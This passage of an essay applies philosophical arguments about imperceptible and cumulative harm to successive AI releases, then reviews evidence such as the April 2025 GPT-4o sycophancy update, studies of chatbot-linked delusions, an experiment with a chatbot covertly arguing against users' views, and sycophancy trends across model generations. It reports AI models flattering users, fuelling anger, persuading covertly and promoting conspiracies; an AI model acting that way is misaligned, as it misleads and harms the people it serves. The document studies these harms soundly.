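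Because institutions take time to build, Kahn adds a temporary duty of restraint for when serious harm is close but not yet inevitable. The duty applies to everyone whose acts would help to cause the harm. She rejects Parfit's less demanding option of asking only the smallest sufficient group to hold back. If one of the five companies needed to save the last region refused, the other four would have held back for nothing. Asking all twenty allows for some refusals and doesn't single anyone out. Kahn allows a few exceptions for people with strong reasons to act, which might cover the release of the model that explains prescriptions in forty languages.

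A joint body could also make the self-torturer's mistake. Andreou argued in 2006 that Quinn's puzzle helps to explain environmental damage even where nobody's interests conflict. A single person or a united group, following understandable preferences, can ruin its surroundings through a series of choices that each do negligible damage. If the twenty companies merged, or if one regulator approved all their models, the companies would no longer be rivals, but someone would still have to decide whether to allow one more small step. Elson notes that governments face the same temptation, because a small rise in one country's aviation taxes may lead to job losses while doing almost nothing for the climate. A joint body therefore needs a limit on the total as much as a single company does.

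The twenty companies might already have a duty as a group, even before any institution exists. Kagan considers this as a way to rescue consequentialism. On this view, the group did wrong because it could have produced a better result by acting differently, even if each member did all that was required of it individually. But if the members don't inherit the group's duty, none of their releases was wrong, and the original problem remains. If they do inherit it, Kagan asks what a member should do when that duty conflicts with its own. The company with the forty-language model can prevent 300 poisonings a year by releasing it, and if the total is certain to reach 6.0%, holding the model back would save nobody. Its share in the group's duty requires it to hold the model back, but its individual duty requires it to release the model. Kagan takes such questions as a reason to look for a solution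 in individual duties alone, though he doesn't claim they are unanswerable.

Kahn's proposal avoids the problem of inheritance, because each person has the duty to organise from the start. The conflict remains, since she holds that other duties can outweigh this one and offers no general formula for weighing them. A developer that makes all twenty releases itself can't appeal to Kagan's question in the same way, because the company that ought to limit the series also decides on each release.

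## Must some release make a difference? Vagueness and the sorites paradox

Such a company may admit that it should have set a limit and still ask which of its releases hurt anyone. Suppose the harm is loneliness. Each release of a chatbot is slightly more enjoyable to talk to than the last, so people who talk to it in the evenings see slightly less of their friends, and over twenty releases they go from contented to miserable. If no user could feel the difference between one release and the next, the company may say that no release made anyone lonelier, and therefore that each release had an expected harm of zero.

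Kagan replies that a case like this is impossible. If people feel worse with release 20 than they did with the starting model, at least one release must have changed how somebody feels.

### Asking the victim

Kagan argues by reductio, deriving a contradiction from the assumption that no state of the thousand-switch torture machine feels any different from the state before it. With every switch off (state 0), the victim is in no pain, and if asked "Are you in pain?" he answers no. He must also answer no in state 1, since a different answer would show that he felt a difference. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so he must still answer no in state 1,000. But he is in agony by then and would obviously answer yes, so the assumption is false.

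More switches and smaller steps would not change the result, as long as the first and last states feel different. Kagan also allows for a steady pain becoming harder to bear over time, by asking what the victim would say if the machine had been in another state for the same length of time.

The victim's answer can move gradually from a firm no to a firm yes. Kagan expects him to say no with less and less confidence, then to be unsure, then perhaps to mention a mild discomfort that he wouldn't call pain. Or the change may show up only in how often he reports discomfort, perhaps ten times out of a hundred in one state and eleven in the next. Even so, there must be a first state in which he hesitates, and that state differs from the one before.

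This seems to contradict the description of the case, in which the victim can't tell any two neighbouring states apart. Kagan explains that two states may seem alike side by side and still differ when the victim compares each with a third. For example, states 66 and 67 might seem the same, even though 66 feels like state 0 and 67 does not. Similarly, two complicated drawings can look identical until you compare both with another drawing. Some people may not want to call such a difference "perceptible". Kagan doesn't insist on the word, as long as they agree that the two states feel different, because how pain feels is what makes it bad.

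This means it isn't enough for the chatbot company to ask users to compare release 12 with release 11. Users may feel the same as always with release 11 and a little worse with release 12, yet notice no difference when they compare the two.

### Fish, voltmeters and blurred boundaries

Nefsky objected that Kagan had presented "a sorites argument as though it were a simple reductio proof". Similar reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, which few people are happy to accept. Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument goes wrong, so Kagan can't simply assume that the faulty part is the claim about neighbours.

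Nefsky also doubted that the victim's answers perfectly reflect his sensations. If he can answer only yes or no, his answer will change suddenly even when his sensations change gradually. Hedden added that people's reports may be affected by things they don't feel, such as tissue damage.

Kagan had partly anticipated the comparison with heaps. In a footnote, he says his argument doesn't solve the sorites paradox and isn't meant to. The paradox depends on the claim that one more grain never makes a heap, which is compatible with one more grain sometimes making a visible difference. Similarly, there may be no exact point where discomfort becomes "pain", even if some steps are more uncomfortable than the ones before.

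Nefsky holds that the boundary may be blurred in reality, not only in our knowledge of it. Chappell quotes two of her examples at length in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). In one, she reinterprets Kagan's overfished lake so that there may be no sharp line between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't. Catching any one extra fish would then make no difference, though catching all of them ruins the village.

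Her other example is a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. Someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is close to one kilovolt, the display could change from 0 to 1 at any moment, and a vibration or a change in temperature probably triggers the change. Nefsky concludes that we can't say the display would have stayed at 0 without the last billionth of a volt. Perhaps the torture victim's nerves work like this too.

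Chappell replies that the fish example confuses a label with what it describes. "Healthy" is a vague word for a fish population, but the number of young the population will produce is not vague. Each fish taken, or every few fish, makes the population slightly less able to recover. We may not know when to stop calling it healthy, but that doesn't change how many fish the villagers have to eat.

He distinguishes the most recent increase in the meter's voltage from the increases that made a difference. With exactly the same vibration, there is some lowest voltage at which the display would have changed. The last billionth of a volt may have been unnecessary, but without enough of the earlier ones the display would have stayed at 0. The same is true of the poisons helpline. If it fails on a day when three of its staff are ill, it fails on that day because of the illness. But the remaining staff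 could still have handled some number of calls, and the releases determined whether the calls exceeded that number.

This seems right about fish and phone calls, where it is easy to say what underlies the vague word. Nefsky has a better example, in which the vague property itself may be what matters. Two poor communities have an equal claim to a large supply of clean water. Fairness requires an approximately even split, and she thinks a few extra drops for one side don't make the split any less fair. Chappell suggests that every drop away from perfect equality might make it very slightly less fair, but he admits that this case is more persuasive than the others and that he has no conclusive argument. So a developer whose models were gradually becoming less fair to some group of users might have a better case for saying that no single release was less fair than the one before.

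### A threshold that nobody need feel

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, asked which side the leading theories of vagueness support. He considered three, which each explain borderline cases differently, such as whether a man of 178 cm counts as tall.

- On the epistemic view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, but nobody knows what it is.
- In three-valued logic, "he is tall" can be true, false or indefinite. There is then a sharp line between false and indefinite, and another between indefinite and true.
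- According to supervaluationism, a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "He is tall" fails this test, because 180 cm would be an acceptable cut-off. But "there is a sharp line between tall and not tall" passes it, because every cut-off is a sharp line.

All three theories imply that there is a threshold between "not in pain" and "in pain", so Kagan's conclusion may be correct even if his proof is not. Philosophers can avoid a threshold, but they then have to accept implausible conclusions. Peter Unger accepted that there are no heaps at all, and someone who said the same about pain would have to say that the victim at state 1,000 is not in pain.

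But these theories place the threshold in the meaning of the word "pain", and the victim may pass it without feeling any change. On the epistemic view, the exact line depends on how speakers use the word. Supervaluationists say it is true that there is a sharp boundary between red and pink, yet nobody will find it by looking at a strip of paint that shades from one into the other. Gunnemyr concludes that if only perceptible differences matter morally, as Kagan's argument assumes, passing the threshold may do no morally relevant harm.

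Gunnemyr is not persuaded by the comparison with a third state either. Between the states that feel like state 0 and those that clearly don't, there may be unclear cases. It may also be unclear where the unclear cases begin, and so on without end. He imagines a victim with buttons for "yes", "no" and "indeterminate" who is asked whether his present state feels different from state 0. The victim presses "indeterminate". Asked whether it is indeterminate, he presses the same button, and he does the same for every further question of this kind. So no state has to be the first that definitely feels different.

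These objections leave Kagan without a proof, but they assume that a difference in pain has to be noticeable to matter. Hedden gives a good reason to doubt this. He imagines a creature that can feel many levels of pain but can tell two of them apart only if one is very slight and the other intense. It would be absurd to say that moderate pain is no worse for this creature than slight pain just because it can't report the difference. People are better at introspection, but not perfect. "Exactly as painful as" is also a stricter relation than "seems as painful as". Hedden argues that if each state were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first.

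It may still be indeterminate whether a given release makes anyone feel worse. The philosopher Theron Pummer suggests in Practical Ethics' *Vagueness and Making a Difference* that this indeterminacy would count against the act. Suppose you could choose between two procedures. The first would certainly leave you as well off as before. After the second, it would be indeterminate whether you are as well off or will suffer horribly for decades. You seem to have a reason to choose the first. Pummer acknowledges a rival view, on which it is also indeterminate whether you have any reason to avoid the act, and says he hasn't settled how much weight such a reason would carry.

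### Elga's lottery

Elga attacks the no-difference argument without first settling any of this. He targets the combination of No Threshold (no level of the discomfort machine is worse than the one before) and Permissible (you may do something if it is guaranteed not to leave the only person it affects worse off).

A machine with four levels is enough to show how the reasoning works. Level 0 causes no discomfort and level 3 is horrible, but assume that no single step up makes things worse for the victim. (This is easier to imagine with 1,001 levels, but the reasoning is the same.) You must choose between two lotteries, in which the roll of a fair die decides which level the victim gets.

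| Die shows | Lottery A | Lottery B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Level 0 | Level 1 |
| 3 or 4 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 5 or 6 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

In every row of the table, whatever the die roll, lottery B puts the victim exactly one level higher than lottery A would. No Threshold implies that this is never worse for him. So choosing B is guaranteed not to leave him worse off, and Permissible implies that you may choose it.

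We can instead ignore the rows and compare the chances. Both lotteries give the victim a one in three chance of level 1 and a one in three chance of level 2. In the remaining third of cases, he has no discomfort under lottery A and horrible discomfort under B. B is worse for him, so with nothing else at stake you may not choose it. Since you can't be both permitted and forbidden to choose B, either No Threshold or Permissible is false.

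Apart from the two claims under attack, Elga needs three premises:

1. If you may give a victim one prospect instead of another, the first is not worse for him.
2. Replacing a chance of one outcome with an equal chance of a much worse one, and leaving all the other chances alone, makes a prospect worse.
3. The machine's top level is much worse than level zero.

The third is given in the story, and the first is hard to deny when only the victim's well-being is at stake. Elga supports the second with an example about lottery tickets. Nobody would swap a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars for one with a one-in-a-million chance of a year of extreme discomfort, whatever other prizes the two tickets shared.

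A defender could reject the second premise by insisting that only the rows matter, but would then have to say that it matters to the victim which faces of a fair die lead to which levels. Suppose we relabel lottery B so that it gives level 3 on a 1 or 2, level 1 on a 3 or 4, and level 2 on a 5 or 6. The chances of each level are the same as before, but B is now obviously worse than A, because the two lotteries differ only when the die shows 1 or 2.

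Elga doesn't rely on what the victim would report, or on any theory of vagueness. He doesn't assume that "exactly as painful as" is transitive, or say how to add up the suffering of several people. He also doesn't have to identify the harmful step. On some theories of vagueness, it is true that not every step is harmless, even though it isn't true of any particular step that it does the harm.

Anyone deciding whether to raise a hand could face a lottery very like this one, artificial as it may look. If you think every number of other hands from 0 to 999 is equally likely, keeping yours down gives the victim an equal chance of every level of discomfort from 0 to 999, and raising it gives him an equal chance of every level from 1 to 1,000. Hedden makes the same point about the torturers' switches. The levels from 1 to 999 are equally likely either way, so raising your hand replaces a one in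 a thousand chance of no discomfort with a one in a thousand chance of the worst.

The loneliness defence fails whichever claim a developer gives up. If it gives up No Threshold, it accepts that some steps make things worse, and the expected-harm view applies. If it gives up Permissible, it can still say that no release left anyone worse off, but that no longer shows that the releases were permissible. However, Elga has not shown that every release is wrong.

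### Travellers on a staircase

Barnett's *No Free Lunch* had already used variation between people where Elga uses variation between possible outcomes. In its example, ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its ten thousand steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before they drink, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top and everyone else move down one step.

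If a single drop can never make anyone's thirst better or worse, nobody has a reason to object. She gains almost a pint and each of the others loses one drop, so there should now be less suffering in total. But there is still one traveller on each step, and the canteens are the same as before. If the travellers all feel thirst in the same way, moving them around can't have reduced the total. If they repeated the move ten thousand times, each move would supposedly be an improvement, but everyone would end up back where they started.

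Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, use an example with three people to make the problem easier to see. The example assumes that one drop of water makes no difference to a person's suffering but two drops do. The numbers in the table are drops.

| Arrangement | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
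| Third | 2 | 3 | 1 |

From the first arrangement to the second, Ann gains two drops and suffers less, while Ben and Cal each lose one drop, which makes no difference to their suffering. So the second contains less suffering than the first. By the same reasoning, the third contains less than the second, and the first contains less than the third. That is impossible if "contains less suffering than" is transitive.

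Carlson and colleagues then consider how Barnett's opponents could reply. Barnett assumes that total suffering falls if one person suffers less and no other individual suffers more. Opponents could say that the travellers who moved down suffer more as a group, though none of them suffers more individually. Some mental states seem to work like this. A committee whose members disagree may become more confused when one of them grows surer of her own opinion, even if no member is more confused than before.

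The reply is ingenious, but Carlson and colleagues have another argument that doesn't depend on Barnett's assumption. Suppose that 100 drops is the smallest amount that ever affects how much a person suffers, and that Dee and Ed have 100 drops each. First, Dee gets another 100 and Ed loses 99. Dee suffers less and Ed suffers no more, so their combined suffering falls. Then Ed gets 100 and Dee loses 99, and it falls again. They now have 101 drops each, so their combined suffering is lower than when they started, even though one extra drop each was supposed to make no difference to it. The argument still works, with slightly different numbers, if the smallest amount that matters is vague.

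Gunnemyr finds Barnett's reasoning convincing and concludes that imperceptible effects can be harms. But Barnett went too far in saying that the travellers will suffer more if you keep your pint. Carlson and colleagues point out that if some drop makes a difference, it doesn't follow that every drop does. There may be long stretches in which an extra drop changes nothing, and your pint may fall in one of them. So a critic who proves that at least one of twenty releases made users lonelier has not shown that release 12 did. The case against release 12 still depends on the chance that it was one of the releases that made users lonelier.

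### Neighbours that nobody can rank

Hedden describes one kind of case in which each step may really be no worse than the one before. A career in philosophy might be neither better nor worse than a career in journalism. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year would make philosophy the better choice, but it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call such options "on a par". This can happen when several things matter and there is no exact rate for trading one against another.

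Hedden adapts the torturers' machine so that, as they flip more switches, the pain gets more intense but also alternates between burning and throbbing. A burning pain is neither better nor worse than a throbbing pain of nearly the same intensity, but the two aren't equally bad either. So no state is worse than the one before it, yet the last is far worse than the first. He thinks climate change may be like this, since a little more warming harms some people and helps others.

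AI releases differ in many respects, unlike the states of an ordinary torture machine, which differ only in pain and so are not on a par. Suppose that every odd-numbered release adds 30 dangerous doses per 100,000 sensitive conversations and removes 10 cases in which the model talks someone out of seeing a doctor. Every even-numbered release adds 30 of those cases and removes 10 dangerous doses. After twenty releases, both harms have risen by 200 per 100,000 conversations. But if nobody can say how many dangerous doses are as bad as one missed doctor's appointment, perhaps nobody can say that any release is worse than the one before it.

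The developer can still tell that release 2 is worse than the starting model and release 4 is worse than release 2, because each pair of releases adds 20 of both harms. Whatever relative weight it gives the two harms, at least ten of the twenty releases will count as making things worse. All the odd-numbered releases do if a dangerous dose is more than a third as bad as a missed appointment, and all the even-numbered ones do if it is less than three times as bad. At least one of these conditions must hold.

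Hedden uses a similar rule, Prospectism, which he takes from the philosopher Caspar Hare. An act is permissible only if there is some consistent way of filling in the missing rankings on which no alternative has a higher expected value. If a torturer thinks that every number of other flipped switches is equally likely, the states in between cancel out, as they do in Elga's lottery, leaving only the first and last to compare. Every way of filling in the rankings puts the first state above the last, so he may not flip his switch, even though he is certain that flipping it won't make things worse.

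Other philosophers reject the rule. Miriam Schoenfield has defended the principle that you may choose either of two options if you are certain that neither will turn out better than the other. Even Prospectism would let a torturer flip his switch if he knew exactly how many others would flip theirs. A developer that makes the whole series may be in that position, because it knows its own plans. The plan is then easier to fault than any one release, since everyone agrees that release 20 is worse than the starting model.

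### Felt harms and counted harms

All the hard cases so far concern harms that consist in how someone feels, or different kinds of harm that are difficult to compare. Kagan thinks imperceptible harm is plausible for the parts of a person's well-being that lie outside experience, and implausible only for things like pain.

Many of the harms that people fear from AI are counts of events. Suppose that criminals use a model to write fraudulent messages, and that with each release they trick 20 more people a month into handing over their savings. If there are already 2,000 victims a month, statisticians might have trouble detecting the increase, but the 20 extra victims lose as much as the others and notice the loss. This is not a sorites series, because each step adds victims, and that difference matters. "Widespread" is a vague word for fraud, but the harm to each victim doesn't depend on whether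 the word applies.

We can't tell who the extra victims are, and the release may harm more people than the net figure shows. A new model might get 300 diagnoses wrong that the old one would have got right, and get 280 right that the old one would have got wrong. The total number of wrong diagnoses rises by only 20, but the release has left 300 people worse off, none of whom can prove it. The lack of proof makes compensation difficult, but it doesn't support the no-difference argument, which depends on a guarantee that the release left nobody worse off.

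Dangerous doses, frauds, computer break-ins and nonconsensual sexual images can all be counted in this way. So can the deaths and financial losses that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. If these harms come in steps, because a helpline or a bank's security team absorbs some of them, this is a triggering case, not a vague one.

However, a count of harmful answers can hide vagueness in its definition, because someone has to decide which answers are harmful. If each release makes every answer slightly more careless, the count may stay level for several releases and then jump when many answers cross the raters' threshold. The jump results from where the raters set that threshold, and people who act on the careless answers may have been coming to harm all along.

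The no-difference argument is most tempting for felt harms, such as loneliness, anxiety and irritation at a flattering chatbot. Other harms are harder to classify. A doctor who relies on a model to read scans may not feel herself slowly losing the skill to read them, but the loss matters mainly because she will miss tumours when the model is wrong, and missed tumours can be counted. A slow change in people's political opinions may also go unfelt, and it can decide an election by a single vote. A decline in the quality of public debate is more like Hedden's case, since debate can become better informed and less civil at the same time, and people may reasonably disagree about whether it has got worse.

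When a felt harm affects enough people, it begins to resemble a harm that can be counted. Suppose the chatbot has ten million regular users, and each of them feels lonelier after only one of the twenty releases. People differ, so it will not be the same release for everyone. If the effects are spread evenly, each release makes 500,000 people lonelier. The company could tell any one user that release 12 had probably made no difference to her, and it would be right about nineteen users out of twenty.

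## How AI harms build up across releases

The example of a developer whose releases raise the rate of harmful advice from 2.0% to 6.0% is hypothetical and simplified. It assumes that every release is worse than the last by the same amount, that the damage persists, and that nothing else changes in the meantime. Real harms may increase in steps rather than steadily. They may depend more on how many people use AI, and for what, than on which model they use. A few releases may account for most of the harm, and some may reduce it. The evidence is thin, but it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that every new model is slightly worse than the one before.

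### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a single event. Under what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system with a badly chosen goal abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything else, including people, to make them. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived, even without such a machine.

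Kasirzadeh describes the mechanism in four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one model.
2. The effects spread to other systems that depend on it, much as one trading error can set off a chain of automated trades.
3. The effects grow, because other systems build on the faulty output or feed it back to where it began.
4. At a critical threshold, one more small disturbance causes an abrupt and possibly irreversible change.

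Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments that are busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response.

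On this account, harm rises both smoothly and in steps, because society's resilience wears away gradually but the collapse is sudden. This is a triggering case like Kagan's overfished lake, except that each disruption lowers the threshold by leaving society less able to absorb the next one. The expected harm from a release of a given size would then be greater late in the series than early, and the early releases would be partly to blame for the increase.

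The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can quickly become global, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since much of what it disrupted has recovered. We also can't tell from the hypothesis how much to blame on any one release, because a new model might contribute to several of the disruptions it describes, such as layoffs, hacking and surveillance, or to none.

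### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of small changes combining badly took place within a single release. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

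The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, newer data and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

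Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which measure a model's answers to prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, yet none of the tests that informed the launch decision measured it. OpenAI launched the new version because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

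The episode shows that adding up the effects of separate changes can be misleading. Suppose that neither of two changes makes a model more sycophantic by itself, but together they raise its sycophancy score by five points. Someone who tests each change separately and adds the results will find a total effect of zero. If the company releases one change and then the other, whichever comes second will appear to cause the whole increase. Neumann and Singh (2026) similarly argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors who check the parts of an AI product, such as its filters, memory and databases, in isolation can miss effects that compound when the parts work together.

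But this change was large and came all at once, so it was easy to notice, and OpenAI could undo it within days. If the same change in behaviour had come in twenty small steps over two years, users might never have seen an obvious difference from one step to the next.

### The same model, used again and again

Harm can also build up without any new release. Li and colleagues compare AI assistants with social media, where each post in a person's feed may be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows only a narrow range of views. They cite research in which people who got approval for expressing moral outrage online became more likely to express it again. An assistant might strengthen this kind of feedback. It can write a new reply to each objection instead of choosing from existing posts, and it may remember what a person said last month or use something it learned about their work when advising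 them on a relationship.

The danger of overlooking harms that build up gradually has been called "trajectory neglect". A dangerous answer leaves a record that anyone can inspect, but a person's slow loss of confidence in their own judgment may not. The causes of gradual harms are also hard to identify. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led them to the assistant, or both.

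This is a good argument for following users over months, but it isn't evidence that AI has the same effects as social media, and Li and colleagues are clear that they are proposing mechanisms to test. The studies they cite have mixed results. In one, three weeks of talking to a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. In another, four-week study, the type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already doing badly.

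*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of whether small influences add up. The researchers built their own chatbot and had registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

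| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent shift in a yes-or-no vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for that vote (percentage points) | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was small and showed no clear sign of growing from week to week. Participants who had more natural openings for the subject in their earlier conversations went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their views shifted no further than the others' did. Two in five people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy.

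The effect may also fade, and influence that fades within days can't build up. The effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the last week. Velez and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish a cause. But in a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it, and well over half of the initial effect remained three weeks later.

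This experiment measured repeated use, not repeated releases. It used the same covert instruction throughout and didn't compare any model with its successor, so we can't infer from it what would happen if each of twenty releases were slightly more persuasive than the last. The results do show that we can't assume many small exposures will add up to a large effect.

Rising capability is not good evidence of rising harm. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) describes studies in which AI went from matching ordinary people at persuasion to beating champion debaters, but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the studies. Newer models seem to have become more persuasive, while the harm people feared from this has yet to show up.

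### Releases and adoption

Reports of mental harm show how hard it is to separate a new model's effect from other events around the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts submitted to a support group by people describing harm to themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusional beliefs. Only 86 accounts dated the start of the harm, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025.

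The sycophantic GPT-4o update and a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations both came out in April, while the number of users was rising. Morrin and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered, if any did. The update was live for less than a week, so it could hardly explain the whole pattern, though other versions of GPT-4o may have had a milder form of the same fault. The accounts also come from people who wanted to report harm, so they can't show how common such harm is.

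*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers 19 people. In the logs, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with its successor, GPT-5. These shares depend on how long each model had been available and how much people used it, so they don't show that GPT-4o was more harmful. The researchers had too little data to say whether the two models differed, and they found sycophancy and delusions in chats with GPT-5 as well.

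No study has yet attributed a social harm, such as a rise in delusions, loneliness or political division, to a particular release. OpenAI traced a change in GPT-4o's behaviour to a particular update but didn't measure how many people that behaviour hurt.

A developer might conclude that adoption is to blame, and this is partly right. OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. A model that flatters people about their essays will do more damage once they ask it about their marriages, even if the model hasn't changed. Such uses can still be a small share of the total. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's economists put emotional conversations at about 1.9% of all chats in 2025.

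But releases and adoption multiply each other. Suppose that sensitive conversations double from 10 million to 20 million a month while the rate of harmful advice rises from 2% to 3%. Harmful answers then rise from 200,000 a month to 600,000:

- The higher rate alone would have added 100,000.
- The extra use alone would have added 200,000.
- The remaining 100,000 arise only because both happened.

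There is no neutral way to assign that last 100,000 to the model or to its popularity. New releases also attract users, so the release may have caused part of the growth in use. A developer could learn more by keeping the old model in service and randomly assigning some existing users to each version for several months. Any difference between the groups would then come from the release rather than from growth in use.

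### Dozens of releases, not millions

There is no agreed count of the past year's major releases, partly because there is no agreed definition of "major". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, besides the two in its main experiment. Their release dates run from before 2024 to about September 2026, which gives a rough estimate of a few dozen releases a year. The sample leaves out some models and counts minor variants the same as flagships. A company can also change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

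Even if the true number of releases is a few hundred, it is far smaller than the number of car journeys or chicken dinners. If forty releases contributed equally to a harm, each would be responsible for 2.5% of it, but real shares are far from equal. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, so one update to it may affect more people than a small company's entire range of models. Models also differ in how strongly they affect each user. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

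A large contribution can be hard to measure. A one-point shift from covert persuasion would change 100,000 votes if it held for ten million voters. But the estimate of that shift had a standard error of 1.36 points, so the experiment couldn't distinguish it from no shift. A similar experiment would need about 37,000 people, instead of the 2,566 who completed the final survey, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point shift.

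### Whether newer models are worse

Unlike the twenty imaginary releases, real ones don't appear to all push in the same direction. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 102 models the same 60 requests for advice and counted the arguments for and against what the user was already inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favour than against. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. On this measure, recent releases have kept the fault without making it worse, though the same fault does more harm as more people use the models.

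Sycophancy was also a poor guide to harm in Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment, in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. People who began with opposite inclinations ended up closer together after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than they did without one. The gap narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to widen. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic removed most of this benefit but still didn't push people further apart. These results are reassuring about everyday choices, but much less informative about people who are lonely or losing touch with reality.

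Few researchers have given the same test to consecutive models from one company. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, did so for three generations of Google's Gemini, using 350 prompts that invited the model to flatter the user or agree with something false or unethical. These are the average scores when the models had no extra safety instructions:

| Gemini generation | Sycophancy (1 = none, 5 = worst) | Change from previous generation | Change from Gemini 2.0 |
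|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 | – | – |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | +0.74 | +0.74 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 | −0.63 | +0.11 |

Gemini 3.0 is much less sycophantic than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5, but about as sycophantic as Gemini 2.0, the fixed baseline at the start of the series. On the expected-harm view, Gemini 2.5 would be at fault for the increase in sycophancy, and Gemini 3.0 would deserve credit for nearly reversing it.

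The study has obvious weaknesses. Keough worked alone, used a Gemini model to score the answers, and checked the scores with five human raters: himself, three family members and one other person. Scores from another company's model mostly matched, so the rise and fall are believable, but the exact figures are less reliable.

Newer models sometimes do clearly better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), several leading models argued for conspiracy theories on request and increased people's belief in them, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. However, an improvement on one measure can hide a decline on another. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic.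 But when a more credible source made the same suggestion, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Opus's lower rate with users therefore partly reflects a general resistance to suggestions, including credible ones. Neither model is the other's successor, but a new release could similarly become less sycophantic and also less responsive to credible sources, and its developer could report only the improvement.

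*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a worsening trend. The study looked for conversations with Claude that might distort people's beliefs, or lead them to make judgments or take actions that didn't reflect their values. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025.

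Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues decline to attribute the rise to any particular model, because different people may have begun sending feedback or users may have come to trust AI more. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had added the same kind of signal to GPT-4o's training just before the model became sycophantic. If several companies train their models on users' approval, successive releases could please customers while drifting in the same harmful direction, without anyone intending it.

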